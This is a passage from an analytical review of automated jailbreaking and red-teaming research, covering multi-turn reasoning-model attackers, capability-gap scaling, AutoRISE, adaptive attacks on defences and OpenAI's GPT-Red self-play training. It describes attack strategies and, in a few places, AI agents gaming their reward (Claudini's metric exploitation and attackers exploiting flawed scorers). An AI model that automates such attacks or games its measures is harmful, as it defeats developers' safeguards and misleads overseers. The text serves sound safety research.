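Each conversation opened with a neutral greeting and ran for ten turns. The attacker's instructions included one of the 70 requests, but the target never received that text directly. Unlike PAIR's target, this one could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to the request gradually. The attacker could also plan in notes that the target didn't see. Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests made 2,520 conversations, with 25,200 replies to score.

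Three other models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged their scores. They reserved a 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. This is a much higher bar than the absence of a refusal. (Two of the judges were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker as well. A judge from outside the experiment would have been a safer choice.)

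### What 97.14% counts

The study's overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any reply got the top score, and each request had 360 chances because it was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target for ten turns each. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of the top score, 97.3% of requests would succeed at least once. Replies in real conversations are not independent, but the calculation shows that the overall rate can be this high even when single attempts rarely succeed. The share of replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime.

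The results varied widely by target. With all four attackers taken together, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the 70 requests (2.86%). The figure was 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 71.43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

The attackers differed almost as widely. The second column below gives the share of requests on which each attacker reached the top score with at least one of the nine targets.

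| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average harm score | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00% | 1.845 | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.192 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.704 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.550 | 32% |

A pairing's success rate can't exceed its target's rate against all attackers or its attacker's rate against all targets. The 12 of the 36 pairings that included Claude 4 Sonnet or Qwen3 235B therefore each had a success rate of at most 12.86%. The 97.14% figure applies to someone who can use four attackers and will accept an answer from any of nine models, which is realistic for a determined person with access to many chatbots. The figure for a single target is more useful to a company that wants to know how its own model would hold up.

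### Why one attacker failed and others stopped

Despite instructions to keep its strategy hidden, Qwen3 235B often listed the questions it planned to ask or explained what it was trying to do, and the targets then refused. In some conversations it also confused the two roles, acting as if its task were to prevent a jailbreak and steering the conversation towards safe subjects.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different problem, which appeared only after the target had produced harmful material. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes objected to the material on ethical grounds and withdrew. At other times it summarised the answer instead of asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target for the first harmful answer and ask nothing further. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for explanations and practical detail, which is why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 reached the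 top score on slightly more requests.

DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals suggest that safety training can limit what a model will do as an attacker, as well as what it will do as a target. Chao and colleagues had suspected that safety training also limited GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three attackers they compared. This limit is a poor safeguard, though, because DeepSeek-R1 usually withdrew only after the target had given the harmful answer.

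### How much the attackers did on their own

The researchers didn't train the attackers for the task, and no person intervened once a conversation had begun. This is good evidence that ordinary reasoning models could automate jailbreaking against many chatbots of 2025. Hagendorff and colleagues go further and say that jailbreaking is now cheap and possible for non-experts.

The attacking models still depended on instructions written by experts. These covered how to conduct a long conversation, how to respond to refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try, and the researchers had refined them through extensive testing. When the researchers replaced the instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear to succeed. The models adapted the plan they were given but invented little. About 85% of their messages used flattery or tried to build rapport, and the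 researchers had suggested most of the strategies they identified. But an expert has to write such instructions only once, and then anyone with a copy can use them.

### Two controls

To test whether the conversations caused the harmful replies, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to each target. The average harm score was below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 had the worst result, but only three of its replies received the top harm score, compared with 63 when the attackers conversed with it.

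This comparison is uneven, because each target had one opportunity to fail on a direct request and 40 in the conversations. If every direct request to DeepSeek-V3 had the same three-in-70 chance of success, 40 independent attempts would raise the rate to about 83%, not far below the attackers' 90%. Simple repetition would surely achieve less than that, since the three successes probably came from unusually easy requests. The study didn't include a control with 40 randomised attempts per request, which would have shown how much repetition alone could achieve.

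The journal version adds a better control, in which the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. It had the same instructions and the same number of turns, and was tested on ten randomly chosen requests. Only four of the 900 replies reached the top score. By the study's measure, this is a success rate between 10% and 40%, depending on whether the four replies answered the same request or different ones. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% on the full set. Ten turns of conversation were evidently not enough without a capable attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but one non-reasoning model and ten requests are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

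The researchers also tested a defence, again on ten requests, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. After every incoming message, they gave the target a fixed reminder to refuse firmly if any part of the conversation had asked for something harmful. Five of 900 replies reached the top score, and the average of the highest scores fell from 4.02 to 2.55. They didn't measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would spoil, and they didn't rewrite the attacker's instructions to deal with it, which a real attacker would do.

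### The judges and the answers

A reply counted as a success if it scored 5 but not if it scored 4, and the judges agreed much more on approximate scores than on exact ones. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses, averaged 0.88 out of 1. Cohen's kappa, which counts only exact matches and subtracts those expected by chance, averaged 0.52. Averaging the three judges' scores helps somewhat, because the average is 5 only if all three gave a 5.

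The three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies, and their average scores closely matched the judges', with an intraclass correlation of 0.93. But at the rates reported for the different categories, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two to eight replies with the top score of 5. The check shows that the judges can rank replies from harmless to harmful, but it barely tests whether they can tell a 4 from a 5, which is the distinction the 97.14% depends on. A sample of 4s and 5s would have tested this better.

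Hagendorff and colleagues verified some of the answers by hand, but they could not check whether all of them would work or run every piece of harmful code. They accept that the target models may have generated false information.

Developers have since replaced all nine targets with newer models. Claude 2.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were each the most resistant target in their experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best PAIR score among the commercial models Deniz and colleagues list. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out between Claude 2.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, resisted PAIR only 41% of the time, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next one from the same company.

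## How attacker ability changes the success rate

Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models the same instructions and the same targets, yet the models' success rates ranged from 13% to 90%. Four attackers are too few to show what makes a model good at jailbreaking. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compared many more and found that success rises with an attacker's general ability. It also found that attacks succeed far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. From this, the paper forecasts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, but the forecast has less support than the finding about attacker ability.

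### Attack success and general ability

The 2026 version of the study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs across model families and sizes. The attackers used four prompting methods similar to PAIR and TAP, in which a model writes prompts much as a human red-teamer would. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers first removed the attackers' own refusals, because a low success rate could otherwise have meant that a model was unwilling to attack, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes was in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues.

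Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rate over the targets rose almost in a straight line with its ability. A company that makes its model more capable will therefore probably also make it better at jailbreaking other models, even if it doesn't intend to. Safety training may keep the model from using this skill, unless someone removes its refusals.

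Scores on the social-science questions predicted attack success better than scores on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This makes sense if an attacker mainly needs to anticipate how the target will react to a particular wording. The researchers conclude that companies should measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate. But a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so the effects of each subject are hard to separate. The result may also depend on the four attack methods, which all rely on persuasive text. An attack based on calculation might favour models that are better at mathematics.

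### The capability gap

To compare an attacker with a target, the researchers convert each exam score s into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(s) = ln [s / (1 − s)]

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. A score of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39, and a score of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20. If the weaker model attacks the stronger one, the gap is −0.81. Logits give more weight to differences near the top of the scale, where a small rise in the score removes a large share of the remaining errors.

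For a fixed target, the success rate follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as the gap changes. Such a curve has the form

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + k × gap))

where b determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and k determines how steep the curve is. Take a curve with invented values that keep the arithmetic simple, b = 0 and k = 2. With a gap of −0.81, the exponent is 1.62 and the ASR is 1/(1 + 5.06), or 16.5%. The table applies the same curve to other scores.

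| Attacker's exam score | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% | Target scores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 83.5% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 50.0% |

The S-shaped curves are compatible with the nearly straight line for average success because the curves for targets of different ability are steepest at different attacker scores. An average over many targets therefore rises more evenly than any single curve.

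A curve of this kind applies to a given number of attempts. If the attacker in the 4.2% cell had 25 attempts at each request, and every attempt at every request had the same independent chance of success, about 400 attempts per request would bring the ASR to 50%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the attacker would probably need more. But a weak attacker with plenty of time can partly make up for its lower ability by making more attempts.

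### A forecast for human red-teamers

Each row of the table shows how the success rate of an unchanging attacker falls as targets improve. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds on half of the requests to an equally capable target, but on only 4.2% when the target scores 95%. Panfilov and colleagues expect a similar decline for human attackers, because people's abilities change little from one generation of models to the next. If they are right, human red-teaming will also become harder to interpret. A company whose testers found nothing couldn't tell whether its model was safe or had become too capable for them.

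The S-shaped curves alone can't establish this forecast. The exponent contains

b + k × logit(attacker's score) − k × logit(target's score)

and for a fixed target the last term is a constant. The curve would fit just as well if the researchers left the target's score out and chose a different b. It therefore shows that better attackers succeed more often against the same target, but not that a target's own ability protects it. Evidence for that has to come from comparing targets, and these also differ in how much safety training their developers gave them.

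Some early Llama models do not fit the pattern. Chao and colleagues also found that PAIR succeeded far less often on Llama 2 7B chat than on GPT-4, a much more capable model. If developers have generally put more work into the safety training of their more capable models, the pattern across targets could partly reflect that work. In that case, a future model with high exam scores but little safety training would still be easy to jailbreak.

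Results with human attackers also suggest that a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. They succeeded against every model, in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and resistance were only weakly correlated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found a weak correlation in data from human attackers (R² = 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance).

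The contest is weaker evidence about safety training, because it tested indirect prompt injection. Participants also knew more than a real attacker usually would, such as the exact action they had to make the model take. Still, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so people didn't run out of ideas during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A forecast that treats human ability as a single point on the scale overlooks these people, whom a company has most reason to worry about.

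The exam scale becomes less reliable as models improve. The difference between scores of 97% and 98% is 0.42 logits, slightly more than the difference between 50% and 60%, so a few questions with wrong answer keys could considerably change the estimated gap near the top. Forecasts about future models rely on this part of the scale.

### Attackers that do not stand still

Attackers can improve too, and in the table an attacker whose score always equals the target's succeeds 50% of the time, however capable both become. People can also use a strong model to write their prompts, as in all these experiments, so their own ability doesn't have to limit them. For a model that no longer changes, such as one that people have already downloaded, the curve predicts that the success rate will rise as attackers keep improving.

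More computation also helps attackers. Wallace and colleagues found that success rose with the number of times an attacker could query its target. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that success rose smoothly with the computation used for attacks, even against models that had trained on examples of attacks. For every model they studied, extra computation helped attackers more than it helped defenders who used this kind of training. They say that larger models trained in this way might eventually give defenders the advantage, so their results don't rule out the outcome that Panfilov and colleagues forecast, but they do suggest that it depends on how much computation each side uses.

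The capability gap also leaves out attackers with no general ability, such as the gradient-based search by Zou and colleagues or the random letter changes tested by Feng and colleagues. The four prompting methods imitate a person writing to the target, so a forecast based on them covers only attacks of that kind. A person can also run a search program written by someone else, or ask a model to write a new one, without becoming more capable.

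### When an agent designs the search

In PAIR and TAP, people write the search procedure and a model writes the prompts. Microsoft's AutoRISE system (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026, *AUTORISE*) also lets a model change the procedure. It uses a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs. In the Paris example, PAIR would look for one question that makes one assistant name the city. A coding agent would write a program that produces such questions for any forbidden city, run it on several assistants and revise it based on which questions worked.

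In each cycle of AutoRISE, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that generates attack prompts with the help of other language models. The system then runs the program on the targets for a fixed time, and three judge models vote on each reply. The agent receives an overall score that rises with both success and variety, and results for each target and each technique. The system keeps the edit if the score has improved and undoes it otherwise. The agent also keeps notes between cycles, so a failed edit can still inform later ones.

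Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to redesign the search matters by running three versions with the same agent, starting program and target (GPT-4.1). Success here means the share of generated prompts that worked, not the share of requests with at least one working prompt.

| What the agent could change | Average success in the last 13 of 30 cycles | Success in the best cycle |
|---|---|---|
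| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and the list of techniques | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

The agent with full freedom did best, but its best cycle was only two percentage points above the best cycle of the agent that could add techniques. Full freedom seems to have helped mainly by keeping success high from cycle to cycle. The comparison covers one target, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be on a more resistant model.

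The capability gap alone does not seem to explain this result, because the agent's and the target's exam scores stayed the same across all three versions while average success in the later cycles ranged from 46% to 79%. An attacker's strength evidently depends on what it is allowed to change as well as on the underlying model. It is also unclear which attacking model's score should be used to measure the gap, since one model designed the search and others wrote the prompts.

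### How well the evolved attacks transferred

The researchers ran AutoRISE twice more and turned the successful prompts from each run into a fixed set of 200. The Standard run targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3. The Frontier run targeted GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to jailbreak. The researchers then tested both prompt sets, and eight existing ones, on five models that neither run had targeted. The table compares the two new sets with the existing set that had the highest average success rate.

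| Model not used in either run | Best existing set | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

On average, the Standard set did 17.0 percentage points better than the best existing set. Much of this gain came from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of a model that the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain falls to 8.5 points. On Kimi-K2.5, the Standard set did slightly worse than the existing one. The attacks transferred to new models, but much better to a close relative than to most others.

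Practising on harder targets produced attacks that transferred more evenly across models. The Frontier set succeeded less often on GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4-mini, but about twice as often on Grok 4 and nearly twice as often on Kimi-K2.5. Its success rates on the most resistant models were still low, at 12.2% on GPT-5.4, one of its practice targets, and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. The existing sets reached at most 1.4% on either model.

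The researchers sent the existing prompts unchanged, and some of those sets contain plain harmful requests with no attack, so the comparison doesn't show that AutoRISE beats a search such as PAIR or TAP that adapts to each new target. A fairer test of the agent's contribution would run PAIR, TAP and AutoRISE against each new model with the same budget.

Gautam and colleagues checked their judges more carefully than many researchers do, using 1,100 replies with human labels. When the judges used the original StrongREJECT criteria, on average about a third of the replies they flagged were not harmful. New criteria reduced this to about 9%. But the replies came from existing collections, and AutoRISE may produce borderline replies that are harder to judge. The same three judges also guided the search, which may have inflated the final success rates.

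Individual prompts succeeded less often when repeated than the attacks did overall. When the researchers resent prompts that had worked, about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. These lower rates would hardly stop an attacker who can send the same prompt several times.

The two runs took about 15 hours and cost $116, or about 7 cents per jailbreak for the Standard run and 29 cents for the Frontier run. A search like PAIR has to be run and paid for again for every new request and target, whereas an attacker can reuse the program and prompts from AutoRISE at little extra cost. The researchers gave the agent nine known techniques and a list of further ideas, so the experiment shows that an agent can improve on human expertise but doesn't show that it can succeed without it.

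In *Claudini* (2026), agents also designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. One agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the way researchers measured progress, raising its score in ways that did not carry over to new requests. The researchers could detect this because they had withheld some requests from the agent.

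## Training models against automated attackers

In adversarial training, a developer runs the same searches as an attacker, collects the prompts that work and trains the model to resist them. This is of little use unless the model also learns to resist attacks that the search didn't produce, and early attempts mostly failed at that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, three of which had trained a model on examples of attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

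OpenAI's GPT-Red is a more ambitious attempt that trains the attacker and the defenders at the same time. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which resisted them far better than earlier models. But most of the published results concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that neither test shows much. The old attacks worked on an earlier model, and the designers may have built the defence to stop similar ones. A general-purpose search ignores how the defence works, whereas a real attacker would study it. Computer security experts therefore assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Image recognition researchers learned this slowly, as variants of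 simple, known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences.

On this view, a failure to break a defence means something only if the testers tried hard.

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack, all of which repeatedly propose prompts, score them and use the best to make new ones. The first uses gradients. In the second, a language model suggests changes to promising prompts. In the third, a language model writes the prompts and is trained with reinforcement learning after each round to write better ones. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

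The three defences that relied on training were Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injection. MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, although it only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. The same kind of attacker also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on harmful requests from HarmBench, the result most relevant to safety training.

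Defences that only add protective wording to the prompt did no better. Two of them let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Most of the filters in the study also failed against adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget, so these results show little about how much computation an attack needs. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat a defence in a day, its security doesn't come from computational difficulty, as a cipher's does. That is the right standard for a model that anyone can download, but the study doesn't measure how much a defence slows an attacker whose account a company is watching.

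The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants as a group succeeded every time, even with limited feedback. The participants were credited with a success if any one of them broke a scenario, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search. But a developer who used only the automated search would have missed nearly a third of these failures.

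Nasr and colleagues think the defences based on training failed because training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks rather than new ones. This problem was already known in image recognition, where the only adversarial training that has given classifiers meaningful robustness generates new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Even that protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

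### How GPT-Red trains

In GPT-Red, Wallace, Nasr and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

The method is self-play, in which models improve by competing. In each round, the defender has a task, such as answering a question from a web page. The attacker has a goal, such as making the defender send private data elsewhere, and one place where it may insert text. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it submits a final version, software inserts the text and lets the defender carry on. The attacker gets a reward if the final attack achieves its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and completing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates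 both models.

Some of the direct injections closely resemble the Paris example. In these, a developer's message forbids the defender from revealing a secret number, the attacker writes the user's message, and a program checks the reply for the number.

In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker (an internal model that doesn't refuse) a fixed number of queries to the defender. It succeeded more often when it could use each result to revise its attack than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Chao and colleagues had found that most of PAIR's successes in 2023 came in the first round or two. Newer models may be better at learning from a failed attempt, though the tasks were also different.

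In a smaller controlled run, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender, and one that kept learning through self-play. On attacks held back from training, the defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of that attacker were also better at beating nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so they had not forgotten old methods while learning new ones.

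### Why one defender was not enough

With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The question-writer that Perez and colleagues trained had done the same. Training rewards the attacker each time an attack works, even if it repeats the same method, and the defender then trains against only that method.

Suppose one assistant names Paris when asked for a postal address, and another names it when asked for a translation. An attacker that faces only the first assistant can learn to ask for an address every time. If it might face either, it does better to probe the assistant before choosing what to ask for.

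OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including its most robust earlier models. Wallace and colleagues tested this approach by training an early attacker against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks that succeeded against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. But training against fixed defenders was not enough by itself. In another experiment, attackers trained this way did well mainly against the defender they had practised on.

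### Keeping the attacker honest

An attacker rewarded for success in a simulated environment might cheat by changing something that no outsider could reach, such as the user's own instructions. Wallace and colleagues used programs and language models to detect such attacks, and gave no reward for them. Each attack could alter only one tool result or a small set of unprotected files.

For jailbreaks, the attacker had to follow two more rules. It could not put the prohibited content in its own message and ask for a translation or another superficial change, because the user would learn nothing new. The conversation also had to look like one a real user might have.

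Despite the checks, some attackers learned to exploit vague rules or flaws in the programs that scored the replies. If a program counts a sensible reply as a violation, the attacker can earn a reward without misleading the defender. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks and use a collection of them as one of their tests. Part of any success rate on those tasks therefore reflects the wording of the rules, just as part of a jailbreak rate may reflect how the judge scores replies.

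### How strong the attacker became

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from the scenarios in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. Wallace and colleagues reported in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The conditions were not quite equal, because GPT-Red could test its drafts on the model it was attacking, while the contestants did not know which model they were facing.

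Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not produce. The experiment couldn't measure the ability to come up with these, because it gave GPT-Red the scenario, the goal and the place to insert the text. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier contest, in which people beat an automated search, since that search had not gone through anything like GPT-Red's training.

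Two other tests better show what the training added. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 ten new tasks that involved stealing simulated data from a coding assistant. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

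### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. To make the tests harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and excluded coding agents from this training.

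| Test | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes, by querying it | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, task collections and an area held back from training | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks saved from the contest | People | No | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
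| One difficult class of direct injection | A specialised automated attacker | No | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The second row is the most informative about generalization, and it has the weakest results. GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks of kinds it had not trained on, but almost half of the attacks in the hardest set still succeeded. No model could score 100% on some of these sets because of errors in the labels and scoring. The perfect score in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from replaying old attacks that people wrote for other models, a kind of test that made weak defences look strong in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

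The figure in the first row is an average over attempts, while GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two can't be compared directly. At 4% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would give a 46% chance of at least one success, though the real figure would probably be lower.

All the robustness results that Wallace and colleagues report for GPT-5.6 are for injections, so they don't show whether the model refuses harmful requests. GPT-Red's training did include refusal jailbreaks, in which the attacker's reward rose and the defender's fell as the defender's reply came closer to a maximally harmful answer. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on these jailbreaks, on multi-turn conversations and on images.

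Success against injections may not carry over to jailbreaks. A model can resist many indirect injections by learning one general rule, to ignore instructions in text from untrusted sources. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to judge the request itself. Jailbreaks are also harder to score, because a simple program can't measure how much a reply would help someone make a weapon.

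### Tested by its own training partner

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied most of the attacks used to test it. The scenarios in the first row of the table were new to GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red was still the attacker. The low success rate therefore shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

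The order of events also favoured the defender. GPT-Red completed its training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. In the test, it could revise its drafts after seeing GPT-5.6's replies, but it could not be trained further against GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against Circuit Breakers was trained against its target in this way. GPT-5.6's own training falls between the two kinds they contrast. The attacks came from a model that had learned through self-play, but as far as Wallace and colleagues describe, that model did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 improved.

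OpenAI had been using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since at least GPT-5.3, and each release became more robust, but GPT-Red still broke models up to and including GPT-5.5. Resistance to one generation of attacker evidently gave limited protection against the next, and the same is probably true of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is "far from solved" and expect each stronger defender to help them train a stronger attacker.

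A better test would be to keep training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, with a stated budget, and report how quickly GPT-Red's success recovered. Independent attackers provide another check, and outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found weaknesses. Neither check could rule out the kind of prompt that Wolf and colleagues proved exists under their assumptions.

OpenAI also ran automated searches specifically for universal jailbreaks. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, these searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, an older Nvidia processor. OpenAI said it used what it learned from automated red-teaming to improve the protections around GPT-5.6, in a description of its preparations for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Automated searches can thus help block jailbreaks even if the model's own safety training stays the same.

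### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request resists every attack, but it is useless. Because attacks are rare, even a small rise in mistaken refusals can block many harmless requests for each attack stopped. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and stronger training makes a model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, the model refuses about 100 more harmless requests for every attack it might stop.

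GPT-Red's injection tasks discourage blanket refusal, since the defender has to finish its original task to earn its full reward. The jailbreak tasks, as Wallace and colleagues describe them, reward the defender only for keeping its reply far from the harmful answer, which a flat refusal always does. The rest of the model's training therefore has to keep it helpful. A model can still end up refusing too much, as OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B did in the tests by Deniz and colleagues.

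Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 for lost capabilities and excessive refusals and say that its normal capabilities were unaffected. Their announcement gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how small a change the tests would have detected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which followed in September, handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer legitimate ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as high-risk. Most users avoid these extra refusals, but they can affect anyone flagged by mistake, such as a security researcher with a legitimate reason to ask.

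### Results for OpenAI's later models

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, unlike those of GPT-5.6, provide evidence about jailbreaks from attackers that had no part in the training. All the Astra tests left out the surrounding filters. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks in biology, cybersecurity and violence, half of them written by an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. In another, attackers adapted to Astra's replies over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the permitted attempts. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

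OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, although it resists prompt injections, refused only 59% when tested without other protections.

Comparisons with older models can overstate how much a new model has improved. OpenAI points out that the attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat past GPT models. A new model with as many weaknesses, but different ones, would still score better. The adaptive test is less vulnerable to this problem because the attackers could look for Astra's own weaknesses, although OpenAI supplied the attackers for both tests.

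OpenAI's figures for prompt injection show more improvement against its own attacker, GPT-Red, than against an outsider's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted GPT-Red's indirect injections in 96.23% of queries and Astra in 99.79%, an 18-fold reduction in failures. The security firm Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks chosen from its public contests. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction, or about 3.5-fold per attempt if the attempts were independent. This is still a substantial improvement. The two tests differ in other ways, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, but the gap suggests that a good part of the improvement against GPT-Red is specific to its style of attack.

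Not all smaller models have improved as much. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives OpenAI's October figures for the two cheaper GPT-6 models. On indirect injections, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%. If the test had not changed, Luna did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both GPT-6 models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-turn jailbreaks, however many attempts the attacker had.

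Robustness can also decline from one version to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and its system card reported that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen during development. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which partly made up for the loss.

Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a related problem before the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's benchmarks when its biological classifiers were turned off. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that benchmark. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them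 throughout.

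## Tests of deployed systems

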